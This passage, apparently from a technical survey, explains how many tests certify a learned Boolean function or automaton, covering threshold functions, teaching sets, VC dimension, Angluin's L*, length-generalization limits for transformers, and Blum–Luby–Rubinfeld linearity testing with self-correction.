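The class also contains every single-point function. A threshold function accepts only the input x if it gives weight 1 to each bit that is 1 in x, gives weight −1 to every other bit, and has a cut-off equal to the number of ones in x, because every other input scores lower. The all-zero function therefore needs all 2^n tests too. So does the function that copies one bit, because changing its answer on any single input produces another threshold function. For example, "bit 1 is 1 and the other bits are not all 0" is a threshold function that differs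 from "bit 1 is 1" on one input.

In *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, Anthony (2026) calls an input essential for a target function if changing the target's value on that input alone gives another function in the class. Every certificate must contain every essential input, because otherwise the altered function would pass all the tests. For threshold functions, the essential inputs are also sufficient, so they form the unique smallest certificate.

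The proof treats the n weights and the cut-off as a point in a space of n + 1 dimensions. Each input defines a plane that separates the settings that output 1 on that input from those that output 0. The 2^n planes cut the space into cones, and all the settings inside one cone compute the same function. The essential inputs correspond to the planes that form the walls of the target's cone. If a function gives the right answer on those inputs, its settings are on the correct side of every wall, so they lie inside the cone and the function equals the target. Every cone here comes to a point, and in n + 1 dimensions such a cone has at least n + 1 walls. So no threshold function has a certificate of fewer than n + 1 inputs.

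All two-bit functions except exclusive-or and its negation are threshold functions, which gives 14. Anthony lists their certificates. The eight functions that combine both bits with AND or OR, with or without negations, need three inputs each. The two constants and the four functions that copy or negate one bit need all four inputs. In this class, certifying "output the first bit" therefore takes more tests than certifying "output 1 if both bits are 1".

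Among threshold functions of n bits, certifying the conjunction of all n bits takes n + 1 tests: the all-ones input and the n inputs with a single 0. If a threshold function accepts the all-ones input but rejects it once bit i becomes 0, the weight on bit i must be positive. When all the weights are positive, every input with more zeros scores lower than an input the function already rejects, so the function rejects it too. Certifying the function that copies one bit takes all 2^n inputs. For 64 bits, the conjunction therefore takes 65 tests and the copying function takes 2^64.

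The average certificate size over all threshold functions on n bits is at most 2n, or 128 for 64 bits. Anthony proves this using a theorem about the number of walls in hyperplane arrangements. The best known bound in 1995 was n². The average weights all functions equally, however, and the ones developers want to certify may be far from average.

One test is enough to distinguish "a is at least b" from "a is greater than b" for 32-bit numbers, but certifying "at least" against all threshold functions of the input bits takes at least 2^33 − 1 tests, or about 8.6 billion. For any 32-bit number c, we can add to a − b a small amount ε for each bit in which a differs from c, and the result is still a weighted sum of the input bits plus a constant. If ε is below 1/64 and the cut-off is ε/2, this function rejects the pair (c, c), accepts every other equal pair, and agrees with "at least" whenever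 the numbers are unequal. Since it differs from "at least" only on (c, c), a certificate must include that pair, and the same holds for all 2^32 choices of c. A similar adjustment produces functions that wrongly accept just one pair in which a is smaller than b by 1, so the certificate must also include all 2^32 − 1 of those pairs.

Restricting the class can remove some of these cases. A function is monotone if changing an input bit from 0 to 1 never changes its answer from 1 to 0. Anthony shows that the smallest certificate for a monotone function, among all monotone functions, consists of the inputs it accepts but would reject if any 1 became a 0, and the inputs it rejects but would accept if any 0 became a 1. For the all-zero function, the certificate is just the all-ones input, because a monotone function that outputs 0 there must output 0 everywhere. For "at least five of the ten bits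 are 1", it consists of the 252 inputs with five ones and the 210 with four, nearly half of all inputs. Monotonicity would not help with the comparison task, because the alterations described above don't change the sign of any weight.

### Teaching one known learner

György and colleagues' bound of 2d + 2 examples implies that the maximum-margin method can learn to compare 32-bit numbers exactly from 130 well-chosen examples, since d is 64. A certificate still needs at least 8.6 billion tests because it has to rule out every wrong threshold function, whereas a training set for one known method only has to lead that method to the right function. Billions of wrong threshold functions also fit the 130 examples, but the maximum-margin method doesn't return any of them.

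In the proof, the maximum-margin weights are the shortest vector for which every accepted input scores at least 2 higher than every rejected input. Only pairs whose scores differ by exactly 2 influence this vector, and by Carathéodory's theorem, at most d + 1 of those pairs are enough to determine it. Each pair contains two inputs, so at most 2d + 2 examples determine the method's choice. The argument requires a target that accepts some inputs and rejects others, so it doesn't cover constant functions. Those are even easier to teach, because the usual form of the method returns a constant function whenever all of its examples have the same label.

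If a developer runs an exact maximum-margin solver on these 130 examples, the theorem guarantees that the result is correct without further testing. If the developer instead receives a linear classifier of unknown origin, right answers on the same 130 inputs do not guarantee that it is correct. Those inputs include at most 130 equal pairs, so more than four billion of the functions that fail on one equal pair would also pass.

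The examples have to suit both the target and the learner. When György and colleagues instead drew examples at random from the inputs nearest the boundary, the number of examples the maximum-margin method needed grew exponentially with the length of the numbers. They also point out that more powerful learners need larger teaching sets, and that finding the smallest one may be infeasible.

### A two-gate circuit with a small certificate

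Adding a second gate makes the class much larger, but some targets in it still have short certificates. Back de Luca and Fountoulakis give an explicit example. For n ≥ 4, let f accept an input if exactly one of its bits is 1 or if all n of them are. One threshold gate can't compute f. For any two bits i and j, f accepts the inputs with only bit i or only bit j set, and rejects the all-zeros input and the input with only bits i and j set. Under any weighted sum, the two accepted inputs have the same total as the two rejected ones, so the accepted inputs can't both be above the cut-off while the rejected ones are both below it.

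Two gates are enough. Write |x| for the number of ones in x. A hidden gate q outputs 1 when |x| ≥ 2, and the output gate accepts when

|x| − (n − 1)q(x) ≥ 1

An input with a single 1 scores 1 because the hidden gate is off. An input with 2 to n − 1 ones scores at most 0, and the all-ones input scores n − (n − 1) = 1.

The smallest certificate for f, among all functions that two threshold gates can compute, consists of the inputs with 0, 1, 2, n − 1 or n ones. Its size is

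C(n, 2) + 2n + 2

where C(n, 2) is the number of pairs of bits. At n = 10 this is 67 of the 1,024 inputs. The competing circuits may use any whole-number weights, treat the input bits differently from one another, and connect input bits directly to the output gate.

Back de Luca and Fountoulakis show that each of these inputs is necessary by constructing, for each one, a two-gate circuit that errs on that input alone. For the input in which only bits i and j are 1, the hidden gate becomes 2|x| − xᵢ − xⱼ ≥ 3. This agrees with q everywhere except on that input, where the left side is 2 and the hidden gate stays off. The output gate's score is then 2, and the circuit wrongly accepts.

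The proof that these inputs are sufficient starts with an arbitrary two-gate circuit that passes all the tests. Among the four inputs formed from bits i and j, the input bits' direct contributions to the output gate still have the same total over the two accepted inputs as over the two rejected ones, so the hidden gate has to make the difference. We can assume that its connection to the output gate has positive weight, negating the hidden gate if necessary, so it must be on for more of the accepted inputs than of the rejected ones. Applying this to every pair of bits, together with the required answer on the all-ones input, leaves two possible patterns. In one, the hidden gate is on for the all-zeros input and for every input with a single 1, but off for every input with two. In the other, it is off for the all-zeros input and on for all but one of the inputs with a single 1. In both patterns,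 the signs of the weights imply that every untested input scores no higher than some tested input that the circuit rejects. The circuit therefore rejects all the untested inputs, as f does.

The same class contains the all-zero function and every single-point function, so certifying the all-zero function against it still takes all 1,024 inputs when n = 10. Certificate size in this class depends on the target, and here the target's values on 67 inputs severely restrict the weights.

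### VC dimension and recursive teaching

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class produce every possible pattern of answers. It largely determines how many random examples a learner needs for a low average error. To see whether it also predicts certificate size, the table compares it with the other properties for several classes on 10-bit inputs. The conjunctions in the table don't negate any bits.

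| Class | Functions | Gap | VC dimension | Smallest certificate | Largest certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 2^10 | 1/2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Conjunctions | 2^10 | 1/1,024 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Polynomials of degree at most 2 | 2^56 | 1/4 | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| All-zero and single-point functions | 2^10 + 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 1 | 1,024 |
| Threshold functions | at most 2^100 | 1/1,024 | 11 | 11 | 1,024 |
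| All functions | 2^1,024 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The single-point class has a VC dimension of 1 because no function in it outputs 1 on two inputs, so no pair of inputs shows all four output patterns. Its largest certificate depends instead on the class containing 2^n functions that each differ from the all-zero function on exactly one input, with a different input for each function.

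A class can also have a large VC dimension and small certificates. For example, we can start with all 2^k functions on k inputs, so that the VC dimension is at least k. We then add 2^k new inputs, one for each function, and have each function output 1 on its own new input and 0 on the others. A single test, on a function's own new input, then certifies that function, however large k is.

VC dimension limits the average certificate size in some classes. Anthony describes a theorem of Doliwa, Fan and colleagues for classes in which the essential inputs always form a certificate. In such a class of two or more functions, the average is less than twice the VC dimension. Threshold functions, monotone functions and the single-point class all have this property. Anthony also gives an example of a class without it, which has three inputs and five functions with values 000, 001, 010, 101 and 110.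 The only essential input for both 101 and 110 is the first one, but the two functions have the same value there, so certifying either of them takes a second test.

Recursive teaching dimension is more closely linked to VC dimension. To compute it, one removes the functions with the smallest certificates from the class, recomputes certificates using only the functions that remain, and repeats until none are left. The recursive teaching dimension is the largest certificate size used in any round. In the single-point class, the first round removes every single-point function, each with a certificate of one input. Only the all-zero function is then left, and its certificate is empty, so the recursive teaching dimension is 1.

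For a long time the only general upper bound on the recursive teaching dimension of a class of M functions was log₂ M, from the halving argument. *Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (2015) improved on this for classes of low VC dimension d, with a bound that grows exponentially in d but only like log log M. Chen, Cheng and Tang then removed the dependence on M. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Recursive Teaching Dimension of Finite VC Classes* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2017) reduced the bound to the order of d². Simon and Zilles had asked in 2015 whether it could be proportional to d, and *Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Compressing Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2025) still describes this as a conjecture.

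These results strengthen the halving argument. The first function removed has a certificate against the whole class, so every finite class of VC dimension d contains some function with a certificate on the order of d² inputs, no matter how many functions the class has. As with halving, the tester can't choose which function this is.

The examples for a function removed later rule out only the functions still present at that stage. Teaching works if the learner knows the order of removal and always returns the last function in that order that fits the examples. In the single-point class, such a learner returns the all-zero function when it has seen no examples. A tester can't certify a model this way, because every model passes an empty set of tests.

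## Adaptive questions and inputs of any length

A tester who knows the target gains nothing by choosing each test after seeing the earlier answers. As long as the model is right, the tester can predict every answer, so the tester always gives a correct model the same list of tests, and that list must be a certificate. Adaptive questions help someone who doesn't know the target, such as an engineer working out the rule an undocumented program follows. Angluin's theory of exact learning deals with that problem, and its results on automata also show how a finite set of tests can cover inputs of every length.

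### Membership and equivalence queries

In a membership query, the learner picks an input and receives the target's output. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a function, and the teacher returns a counterexample if it is wrong. The learner must succeed even if the teacher picks the least helpful counterexample. In proper learning, every proposed function must come from the hypothesis class.

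One equivalence query can replace exponentially many tests. In the single-point class, certifying the all-zero function requires testing all 2^n inputs. A learner who proposes the all-zero function in an equivalence query either learns that it is correct or receives the one input on which the target outputs 1, which identifies the target. With membership queries alone, the learner might have to try every input.

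### Learning an automaton

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and outputs 1 if it ends in an accepting state. Running parity, which is 1 if a string of any length contains an odd number of ones, needs two states, "even" and "odd". Reading a 1 switches the state, reading a 0 leaves it unchanged, and only "odd" is accepting.

Angluin (1987), in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, showed that membership and equivalence queries together are enough to learn any finite automaton exactly. In the version of her method, L*, in the lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, the learner keeps one access string for each state found so far and a list of suffixes for telling states apart. It treats two strings as leading to the same state if, for every suffix on the list,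 appending that suffix to either string gets the same answer. At the start, the empty string is the only access string and the only suffix.

For running parity, L* asks five membership queries:

| String | Answer | What the learner concludes |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 0 | The starting state rejects |
| 0 | 0 | Reading 0 stays in the starting state |
| 1 | 1 | Reading 1 leads to a new state, which accepts |
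| 10 | 1 | Reading 0 stays in the new state |
| 11 | 0 | Reading 1 returns to the starting state |

Every state now has a destination for each symbol, so the learner proposes this automaton, and the teacher confirms it.

Other targets require counterexamples. Suppose the target accepts strings in which the number of ones leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The answers on the empty string, 0 and 1 are all 0, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. If the teacher replies with 111, the learner replaces longer and longer prefixes of 111 with the access strings that its automaton assigns to them. Replacing nothing gives the target's answer, 1, and replacing the whole string gives the automaton's wrong answer, 0, so the answer must change along the way. It changes at the first replacement, where the empty string replaces the first 1 and leaves 11, which the target rejects.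 The string 1 therefore leads to a different state from the empty string, and the suffix 11 separates them. The next proposal has two states and still rejects everything. The same counterexample then reveals a third state, further membership queries reveal a fourth, and the third proposal is correct.

Each counterexample adds at least one state, so a target with m states needs at most m equivalence queries. If the alphabet has s symbols and no counterexample is longer than n, L* also needs at most about m²(1 + s) + m log₂ n membership queries. For a 100-state automaton on binary strings, with counterexamples of up to 1,000 symbols, that is about 31,000 membership queries.

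### Random tests in place of the equivalence query

The learner can replace the equivalence query by testing its i-th proposal on (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)/ε random inputs. A proposal with an error rate above ε then passes with probability at most δ/2^i. These probabilities add up to at most δ over the whole run, so the learner meets the PAC standard but may not identify the target exactly.

L* can then stop at a badly wrong answer. Suppose the target accepts exactly the strings that begin with a particular 20-bit password, which takes an automaton of 22 states. The target rejects the empty string, 0 and 1, so L* proposes a one-state automaton that rejects everything. If it is tested on a thousand random strings of 20 or more bits, there is about a 99.9% chance that none begins with the password. L* then returns this automaton, which is wrong on every string the target accepts but still meets the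 PAC standard for any ε above one in a million.

### Certificates of non-membership

The word "certificate" has another meaning in the theory of queries. For a function f outside a class, a certificate of non-membership is a set of inputs such that no function in the class agrees with f on all of them. The values of f on these inputs prove that the class assumption is false, whereas the certificates described so far rely on that assumption.

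If a function isn't a parity, three inputs are always enough to prove it. A function that satisfies f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) (mod 2) for every pair of inputs is a parity, because its answers on the single-bit inputs determine the rest. Any other function must break this rule for some x and y, so its answers on x, y and x + y are enough. For example, "bit 1 or bit 2 is 1" answers 1 on 100, 010 and 110, but a parity that answers 1 on the first two must answer 0 on the third.

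Hellerstein, Pillaipakkamnatt and colleagues (1996), in *How Many Queries Are Needed to Learn?*, gave a complete characterisation of the classes that a proper learner can learn with polynomially many membership and equivalence queries. They are the classes in which every function outside the class has a certificate of non-membership of polynomial size. Tibor Hegedüs independently proved a parallel result. Arias, Feigelson and colleagues (2006), in *Polynomial Certificates for Propositional Classes*, state the relation in numbers. If the class has M functions and k inputs are enough to certify non-membership for every function outside it, with k as small as possible, then the number of queries needed lies between k and k log₂ M. (The full theorem also lets the learner propose functions with somewhat longer formulas than the target's.)

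Learning takes at least k queries. Suppose a learner always succeeds within q queries. Pick any f outside the class and answer the learner's queries as if f were the target. Every proposal is in the class, so it differs from f on some input, which can be returned as a counterexample. After q queries, no proposal has been accepted. If some g in the class agreed with f on all the inputs involved, the same answers would also be correct for g, and the learner would have failed to learn g within q queries. So no such g exists, and those inputs, at most q of them, are a certificate of non-membership for f.

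The upper limit comes from halving the version space. On each input, the majority function gives the answer that most of the remaining functions give. If the majority function is in the class, the learner proposes it, and any counterexample removes at least half of the remaining functions. If it is not in the class, it has a certificate of at most k inputs, and the learner asks for the target's answers on those inputs. Because the target is in the class, it must differ from the majority function on at least one of them, and that answer also removes at least half of the remaining functions. After about log₂ M rounds, only one function remains.

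A class can have small certificates of non-membership even if some functions in the class need large certificates. In the single-point class, two inputs with the answer 1 prove non-membership, but certifying the all-zero function takes 2^n inputs. Hegedüs's theorem on learning with membership queries alone uses a measure that covers functions inside and outside the class. For each function, it is the number of answers needed to leave at most one member of the class that fits them. The exclusion dimension is the largest such number over functions outside the class only. It is 1 for the single-point class, because one input with the answer 1 leaves a single candidate.

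Arias and colleagues construct certificates for several kinds of logical formula. One kind joins up to m conditions with "or", and each condition requires certain bits to be 1. Suppose the shortest such formula for a function has more than m conditions. The certificate uses m + 1 of these conditions. For each one, it includes the input in which only the required bits are 1, which the function accepts. For each pair of conditions, it also includes the input in which only the bits required by both are 1, which the function rejects. A formula with only m conditions would have to accept two of the m + 1 accepted inputs through the same condition. That condition could require only bits that are 1 in both inputs, so the formula would wrongly accept the input for that pair. For m = 10, the certificate has 66 inputs, however many bits each input has.

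A class that has polynomial certificates can lose them when it is enlarged. Horn formulas are lists of rules of the form "if these bits are all 1, then that bit is 1" or "these bits are not all 1". They have polynomial certificates, and so do formulas in which each bit is either always negated or never negated. Renamable Horn formulas, which become Horn formulas after swapping 0 and 1 in some of the bits, include both kinds. Arias and colleagues prove that certificates for renamable Horn formulas can be exponentially large, so no proper learner can learn this class with polynomially many queries.

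### A finite test for infinitely many strings

If two automata with a and b states disagree on some string, they disagree on one of at most a + b − 2 symbols. To prove this, we pool the states of both automata and group together those that give the same answers on every continuation of up to k symbols. At k = 0 there are at most two groups, the accepting and the rejecting states. Each time k rises by one, either some group splits or nothing changes, and once nothing changes, no group splits again. The pool has only a + b states, so there can be at most a + b − 2 splits. If the two starting states are still in the same group after that many steps, the automata agree on every string. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) uses the case of equal sizes, in which two automata with at most c states each either agree on every string or disagree on one of at most 2c − 2 symbols.

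Running parity has two states, so any automaton with at most five states that computes something different must differ from it on some string of length 5 or less. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 such strings, including the empty one. An automaton with at most five states that gives the correct output on all 63 therefore computes running parity at every length.

Testing only up to length 4 would not be enough. A five-state automaton can count ones up to four, give the correct answer at each count, and then stay in its last state when more ones arrive. It is right on all 31 strings of length up to 4 and wrong on 11111. Similarly, a six-state automaton that counts to five passes all 63 tests up to length 5 and fails on 111111. The certificate therefore requires a limit on the number of states.

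### Conformance testing and the W-method

Engineers who test protocols and controllers face this problem when they have a specification in the form of a state machine and a device whose internals they can't see. Checking such a device against its specification is called conformance testing. The W-method, which Tsun Chow published in 1978, assumes that the tester can reset the device and that it has at most N states. If the specification has m states, each test joins three strings together:

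- an access string that leads to a chosen state of the specification
- any string of up to N − m + 1 symbols
- a suffix from a set W that can tell any two states of the specification apart

If the device passes, the access strings must lead to m different states, because the suffixes separate them. Each additional symbol reaches at least one new state until none are left, so N − m symbols are enough to reach them all. The remaining symbol tests the transitions out of each state.

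For running parity, the access strings are the empty string and 1, and W contains only the empty string, because the answer itself separates "even" from "odd". With N = 5, the method needs 47 tests, namely all 31 strings of length up to 4 and the 16 strings of length 5 that begin with 1. With N = 2, it needs exactly the five strings that L* queried.

The number of tests for running parity is 1.5 × 2^N − 1, or about 1.6 million for N = 20. No other method could do much better. For any password of N − 2 bits, an automaton with N states can give correct parities unless the string begins with that password, in which case it switches to the wrong parity once it has read the whole password. Each test begins with at most one such password, so a certificate needs at least 2^(N − 2) tests, or 262,144 for N = 20.

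A tester can also use the W-method to answer the equivalence queries in L*. If the limit on states is correct, the learned model is guaranteed to be exact, which isn't true with random sampling. But the limit has to come from knowledge of the device, and it can easily be too large to use. A program with 20 bits of memory may have about a million states, and researchers who extract automata from trained networks face far larger numbers.

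### Which transformer classes have a computable length limit

The same question applies to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. If a transformer is correct on every string up to some length, must it be correct on all longer ones? Only finitely many functions have descriptions within a given size limit, so there is always some finite length at which any two of them that differ will already have differed on some string. To use this fact, a tester must also be able to calculate that length.

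Chen and colleagues prove that a computable limit on string length exists exactly when some algorithm can decide whether two descriptions define the same function. Given a computable limit, the algorithm compares the two functions on every string up to that length. Conversely, a tester who has such an algorithm lists all pairs of descriptions up to the given size, uses the algorithm to discard the pairs that define the same function, and searches for the shortest string that separates each remaining pair. The length of the longest of these strings is the limit.

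Much of the work on transformers uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the symbols seen so far and compare the counts. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) settled which of the main classes have a computable limit. The table combines its results with those of Chen and colleagues.

| Class | Length that is enough to separate any two functions |
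|---|---|
| Automata with at most c states | 2c − 2 |
| Context-free grammars | No computable limit |
| A simple one-layer form of C-RASP, constants up to T | Order of T² |
| A restricted two-layer form of C-RASP, K heads, constants up to T | T^(O(K)) |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | No computable limit |
| Transformers with two or more layers that don't round inside attention | No computable limit |
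| Fixed-precision transformers | Exponential in model size |

The impossibility result for C-RASP relies on the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, that no algorithm can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Yang and colleagues show how to turn any such equation into a C-RASP program that accepts exactly the strings that encode a solution. Each variable's value is the number of times its letter appears. To encode x · y = z with x = n and y = m, the string begins with n copies of x and then repeats a block m times. Each block contains n copies of z, one y, n copies of a marked z and one marked y. The string for 2 × 3 = 6 contains two x's, three unmarked y's and six unmarked z's. The program uses the marked letters to check, by comparing counts, that every block has the right size.

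An equation has no solution exactly when its program rejects every string. If a tester could calculate how long the tests must be to certify the constant answer "no", running those tests would decide whether the equation has a solution. So the tester can't calculate that length, even for two-layer programs. The same is true of transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the string.

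This does not contradict Chen and colleagues' limit for two layers, because their restricted programs lack constant terms and can't express conditions such as "at most four more a's than b's". *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo and colleagues, 2025) also gives limits for certain two-layer transformers. Its model requires parts of the network to respond smoothly to small changes in their inputs, whereas Yang and colleagues argue that simulating C-RASP seems to require abrupt changes.

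Real hardware also rounds inside attention, and for these fixed-precision transformers the limit is computable but very large. Yang and colleagues give the example of a one-layer transformer with p bits of precision that accepts a string if it contains at least 2^p a's. With 16 bits, it gives the same answers as a transformer that always answers "no" on every string shorter than 65,536 symbols. The number of binary strings up to that length has nearly 20,000 digits.

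Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, calculate explicit limits on the length of the shortest input on which two transformers disagree. The limits apply to fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings, the signals that tell a network where each symbol stands. They build an automaton that follows both transformers and moves to a failure state when their outputs differ. The automaton never returns to a state it has left, so the longest possible chain of state changes limits the length of the shortest disagreement. For a two-symbol alphabet and a fixed number format, one of their limits grows with the square of the number of layers.

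No transformer of this kind can compute running parity at every length. Each one behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left, so on a long enough run of ones it must settle in one state and repeat the same answer, while the correct answer keeps alternating. The five-state automaton that stops counting at four fails in this way. Because parity is outside the class, a transformer that passes every parity test up to some length will still fail at some greater length.

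Even with a limit on length, a tester need not run every string up to that limit. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the shortest useful tests are often very repetitive, such as a thousand a's followed by a b, and can be written compactly by recording how many times each part repeats. For positive C-RASP, a form of the language equivalent in power to fixed-precision transformers, if two programs ever disagree, they disagree on some string whose compact form has length polynomial in the size of the programs. This lowers the bound on the number of tests from doubly exponential to exponential in program size.

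Zetzsche and colleagues use this to explain why transformers struggle to compute the parity of the number of a's in strings that contain at most k of them. C-RASP can express this task, so by the leading theory transformers should learn it at every length, but in experiments they fail even at k = 50. The known program for the task has size polynomial in k, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in k. Checking only whether a string has more than k a's takes a much smaller program, with a bound polynomial in k, and transformers do much better on it. The explanation is plausible, but the exponential bound is an upper bound, so learning the parity task may not require that many examples.

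If some error is acceptable, random strings can replace exhaustive testing, and making them longer can greatly reduce the number needed. Let C be the length limit for a pair of fixed-precision transformers. With an alphabet of s symbols, each random symbol has a probability of at least 1/s of moving Henry and colleagues' automaton out of its current state, provided it can still leave that state. In the worst case, a string must cause C such moves before it reveals a disagreement. With two symbols and C = 20, a random string of length 20 then reveals the disagreement with probability 2^(−20), while one of length 40 reveals it with probability at least 56%. Doubling the length therefore cuts the number of examples in their bound by a factor of about 590,000. Their theorem limits the error rate at every greater length, but it assumes randomly drawn strings and a learner that fits all its examples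 perfectly, and it does not guarantee zero error.

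## Checking by queries that a model is a parity, and correcting it if it is close

The n inputs of a parity certificate prove a model correct only if the model computes a parity. A tester who can see the model's answer to any input, but can't look inside the model, can prove that it is not a parity by finding one pair of inputs that breaks the rule f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) (mod 2). Checking every pair is impossible for long inputs. Around 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld worked out how much a tester can learn from random pairs.

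### The Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test

O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, describe one round of the test as follows:

1. Choose two inputs x and y independently and uniformly at random.
2. Get the model's answers on x, y and x + y.
3. Pass the model if f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) (mod 2).

A parity passes every round. A function that disagrees with every parity on at least a fraction ε of inputs fails each round with probability at least ε. If ε is 1%, the chance of passing 1,375 rounds is below one in a million, however long the inputs are. The tester doesn't need to know the correct answers, because the test only compares the model's answers with each other.

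For small distances, we can get an even better bound by counting disagreements. The nearest parity passes every round, so the model fails exactly when it disagrees with that parity on an odd number of the three inputs. Each input is uniformly random, so the model disagrees on it with probability ε. Any two are independent, so it disagrees on both with probability ε². The failure probability is therefore at least 3ε − 6ε², which is 2.94% when ε is 1%. But this bound falls to zero as ε approaches one half, so it doesn't rule out that a function far from every parity could pass.

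A proof that O'Donnell and Tan credit to Bellare and colleagues (1996) works however far the model is from the nearest parity. Let F(x) be 1 where the model answers 0 and −1 where it answers 1, and let χₛ be the parity with hidden vector s, written the same way. The Fourier coefficient c(s) is the average of F(x)χₛ(x) over all inputs. It equals the fraction of inputs on which the model agrees with that parity minus the fraction on which it disagrees, so the nearest parity has the largest coefficient, 1 − 2ε. F is the sum of all the parities χₛ, each multiplied by its coefficient, and the squares of the coefficients sum to 1.

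The model passes a round when F(x)F(y)F(x + y) = 1 and fails when it is −1, so the probability of passing is one half plus half the average of this product. To find the average, we replace each F by its sum of parities. The average of χₛ(x)χₜ(y)χᵤ(x + y) is 1 if s, t and u are all equal and 0 otherwise, so only the cubes of the coefficients remain:

P(pass) = ½ + ½ Σ c(s)³ ≤ ½ + ½ · max c(s) · Σ c(s)² = ½ + ½(1 − 2ε) = 1 − ε

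For example, the majority of three bits has a coefficient of ½ for each single bit, −½ for the parity of all three, and 0 for the rest. Its distance from the nearest parity is ¼, since it differs from "copy bit 1" on a quarter of inputs. The cubes of its coefficients add up to ¼, so it passes a round with probability 5/8 and passes all of ten rounds less than 1% of the time.

*Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) notes that the test also works for functions between any two finite groups, where it again checks whether f preserves addition, and that the number of queries needed is proportional to 1/ε.

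### Passing the test never proves zero error

If we change a parity's answer on one input, the resulting function is at distance 2^(−n) from the nearest parity and fails a round with probability about 3/2^n. A round can fail only if it includes the changed input, which the tester doesn't know. With 64-bit inputs, a tester running a billion rounds a second would need about 135 years for an even chance of catching the change.

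More generally, *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) states that, for small ε, functions far from every parity fail the test at a rate of at least order ε, and functions close to a parity fail it at a rate of at most order ε.

No other choice of queries can reliably catch a single wrong answer without covering a large share of the inputs. Suppose a tester queries a model that computes a parity on q inputs and accepts it. If the model's answer on one random input is then changed, the tester sees the same answers and accepts again unless it queries that input. The chance of catching the change is therefore at most q/2^n, and an even chance of catching it requires querying half of all inputs. By the same reasoning, finding errors scattered over a random fraction ε of inputs takes on the order of 1/ε queries. *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023) analyses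 extensions of the test that query more inputs in each round, but this lower limit applies to them too.

Adding the n-input certificate doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model computes the wrong parity of 64 bits, except on the 64 inputs with a single 1, where it gives the target's answers. The model is wrong on about half of all inputs, but it passes the certificate, which consists of those 64 inputs. It also almost certainly passes a billion random rounds, because it differs from a parity on at most 64 of the 2^64 inputs.

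A model within 1% of a wrong parity matches the target on a random input with probability at most 51%, so its chance of matching on 21 random inputs is below one in a million. A model that passes these 21 comparisons and the 1,375 rounds of the Blum–Luby–Rubinfeld test therefore very probably errs on less than 1% of inputs. Comparing the model with the target on 1,375 random inputs would support the same conclusion without the test, but the test reduces the number of correct answers needed from 1,375 to 21, which matters when they are hard to obtain.

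These results assume uniformly random inputs. If each bit of x and y is 1 with probability 10%, each bit of x + y is 1 with probability 18%, so the third query comes from a different distribution. *Biased Linearity Testing in the 1% Regime* (2025) studies tests adapted to such inputs.

### Correcting a model that is close to a parity

A model that is close to a parity can still be wrong on the input a user cares about. However, the user can recover the parity's value on any input x from the model's answers on other inputs. O'Donnell and Tan describe the method, which is to choose a random string r and compute

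f(x + r) − f(r) (mod 2)

If the model agrees with the parity on both x + r and r, the result is the parity's value on x. Each input is uniformly random even though x is fixed, so the model is wrong on each with probability at most ε. The result is therefore wrong with probability at most 2ε for any x.

For example, take the parity of bits 1 and 3, and a model that computes it correctly except on 111, where it answers 1 instead of 0. To correct the answer on 111, the user adds the model's answers on two inputs whose sum is 111. There are four such pairs:

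| Pair of inputs | Model's answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 000 and 111 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 100 and 011 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 010 and 101 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| 001 and 110 | 1 and 1 | 0 |

Three of the four pairs give the right answer, 0, so a random pair gives the wrong answer with probability 1/4. This is exactly 2ε, since the model is wrong on a fraction ε = 1/8 of inputs.

Repeating this with fresh random strings and taking the majority makes an error much less likely. If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs, each vote is wrong with probability at most 2%. A majority of eleven votes is wrong only if at least six votes are wrong, and the probability of that is at most about 1 in 37 million. The procedure calls the model 22 times for each answer.

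This guarantee covers every input, including those on which the model is always wrong. But it applies only to the whole procedure of random strings and voting, so the network still makes the same errors when someone uses it directly. The procedure recovers whichever parity is nearest to the model, and if that is not the target, the corrected answers consistently follow the wrong function.

With more votes, the user can choose the random strings once and reuse them for every input. For 64-bit inputs and a model with 1% errors, a majority of 47 votes is wrong on any particular input with probability below about 10^(−26). Multiplying by the 1.8 × 10^19 possible inputs gives a chance of at most about 2 in 10 million that the chosen strings fail on any input. So with probability above 99.9999%, the result is a fixed program that computes the parity correctly on every input, even though the network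 it uses is wrong on 1% of them.

For parities, it is easier to read the hidden vector from the corrected answers on the n inputs with a single 1, then compute the parity directly and discard the network. With 64 bits and eleven votes per bit, this takes 1,408 calls. Self-correction is more useful for functions that take a lot of computation or have no short description that a user could recover this way.

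### Which other tasks allow self-correction

The method works for any task in which we can compute the answer on a given input from the answers on a few other inputs, each uniformly random on its own. Computer scientists call such tasks random self-reducible. The table lists some standard examples.

| Task | One vote on the answer | Calls per vote |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of x | f(x + r) − f(r) | 2 |
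| Polynomial in x of degree at most 2, modulo 2 | Sum of f at x + r, x + s, x + t, x + r + s, x + r + t, x + s + t and x + r + s + t | 7 |
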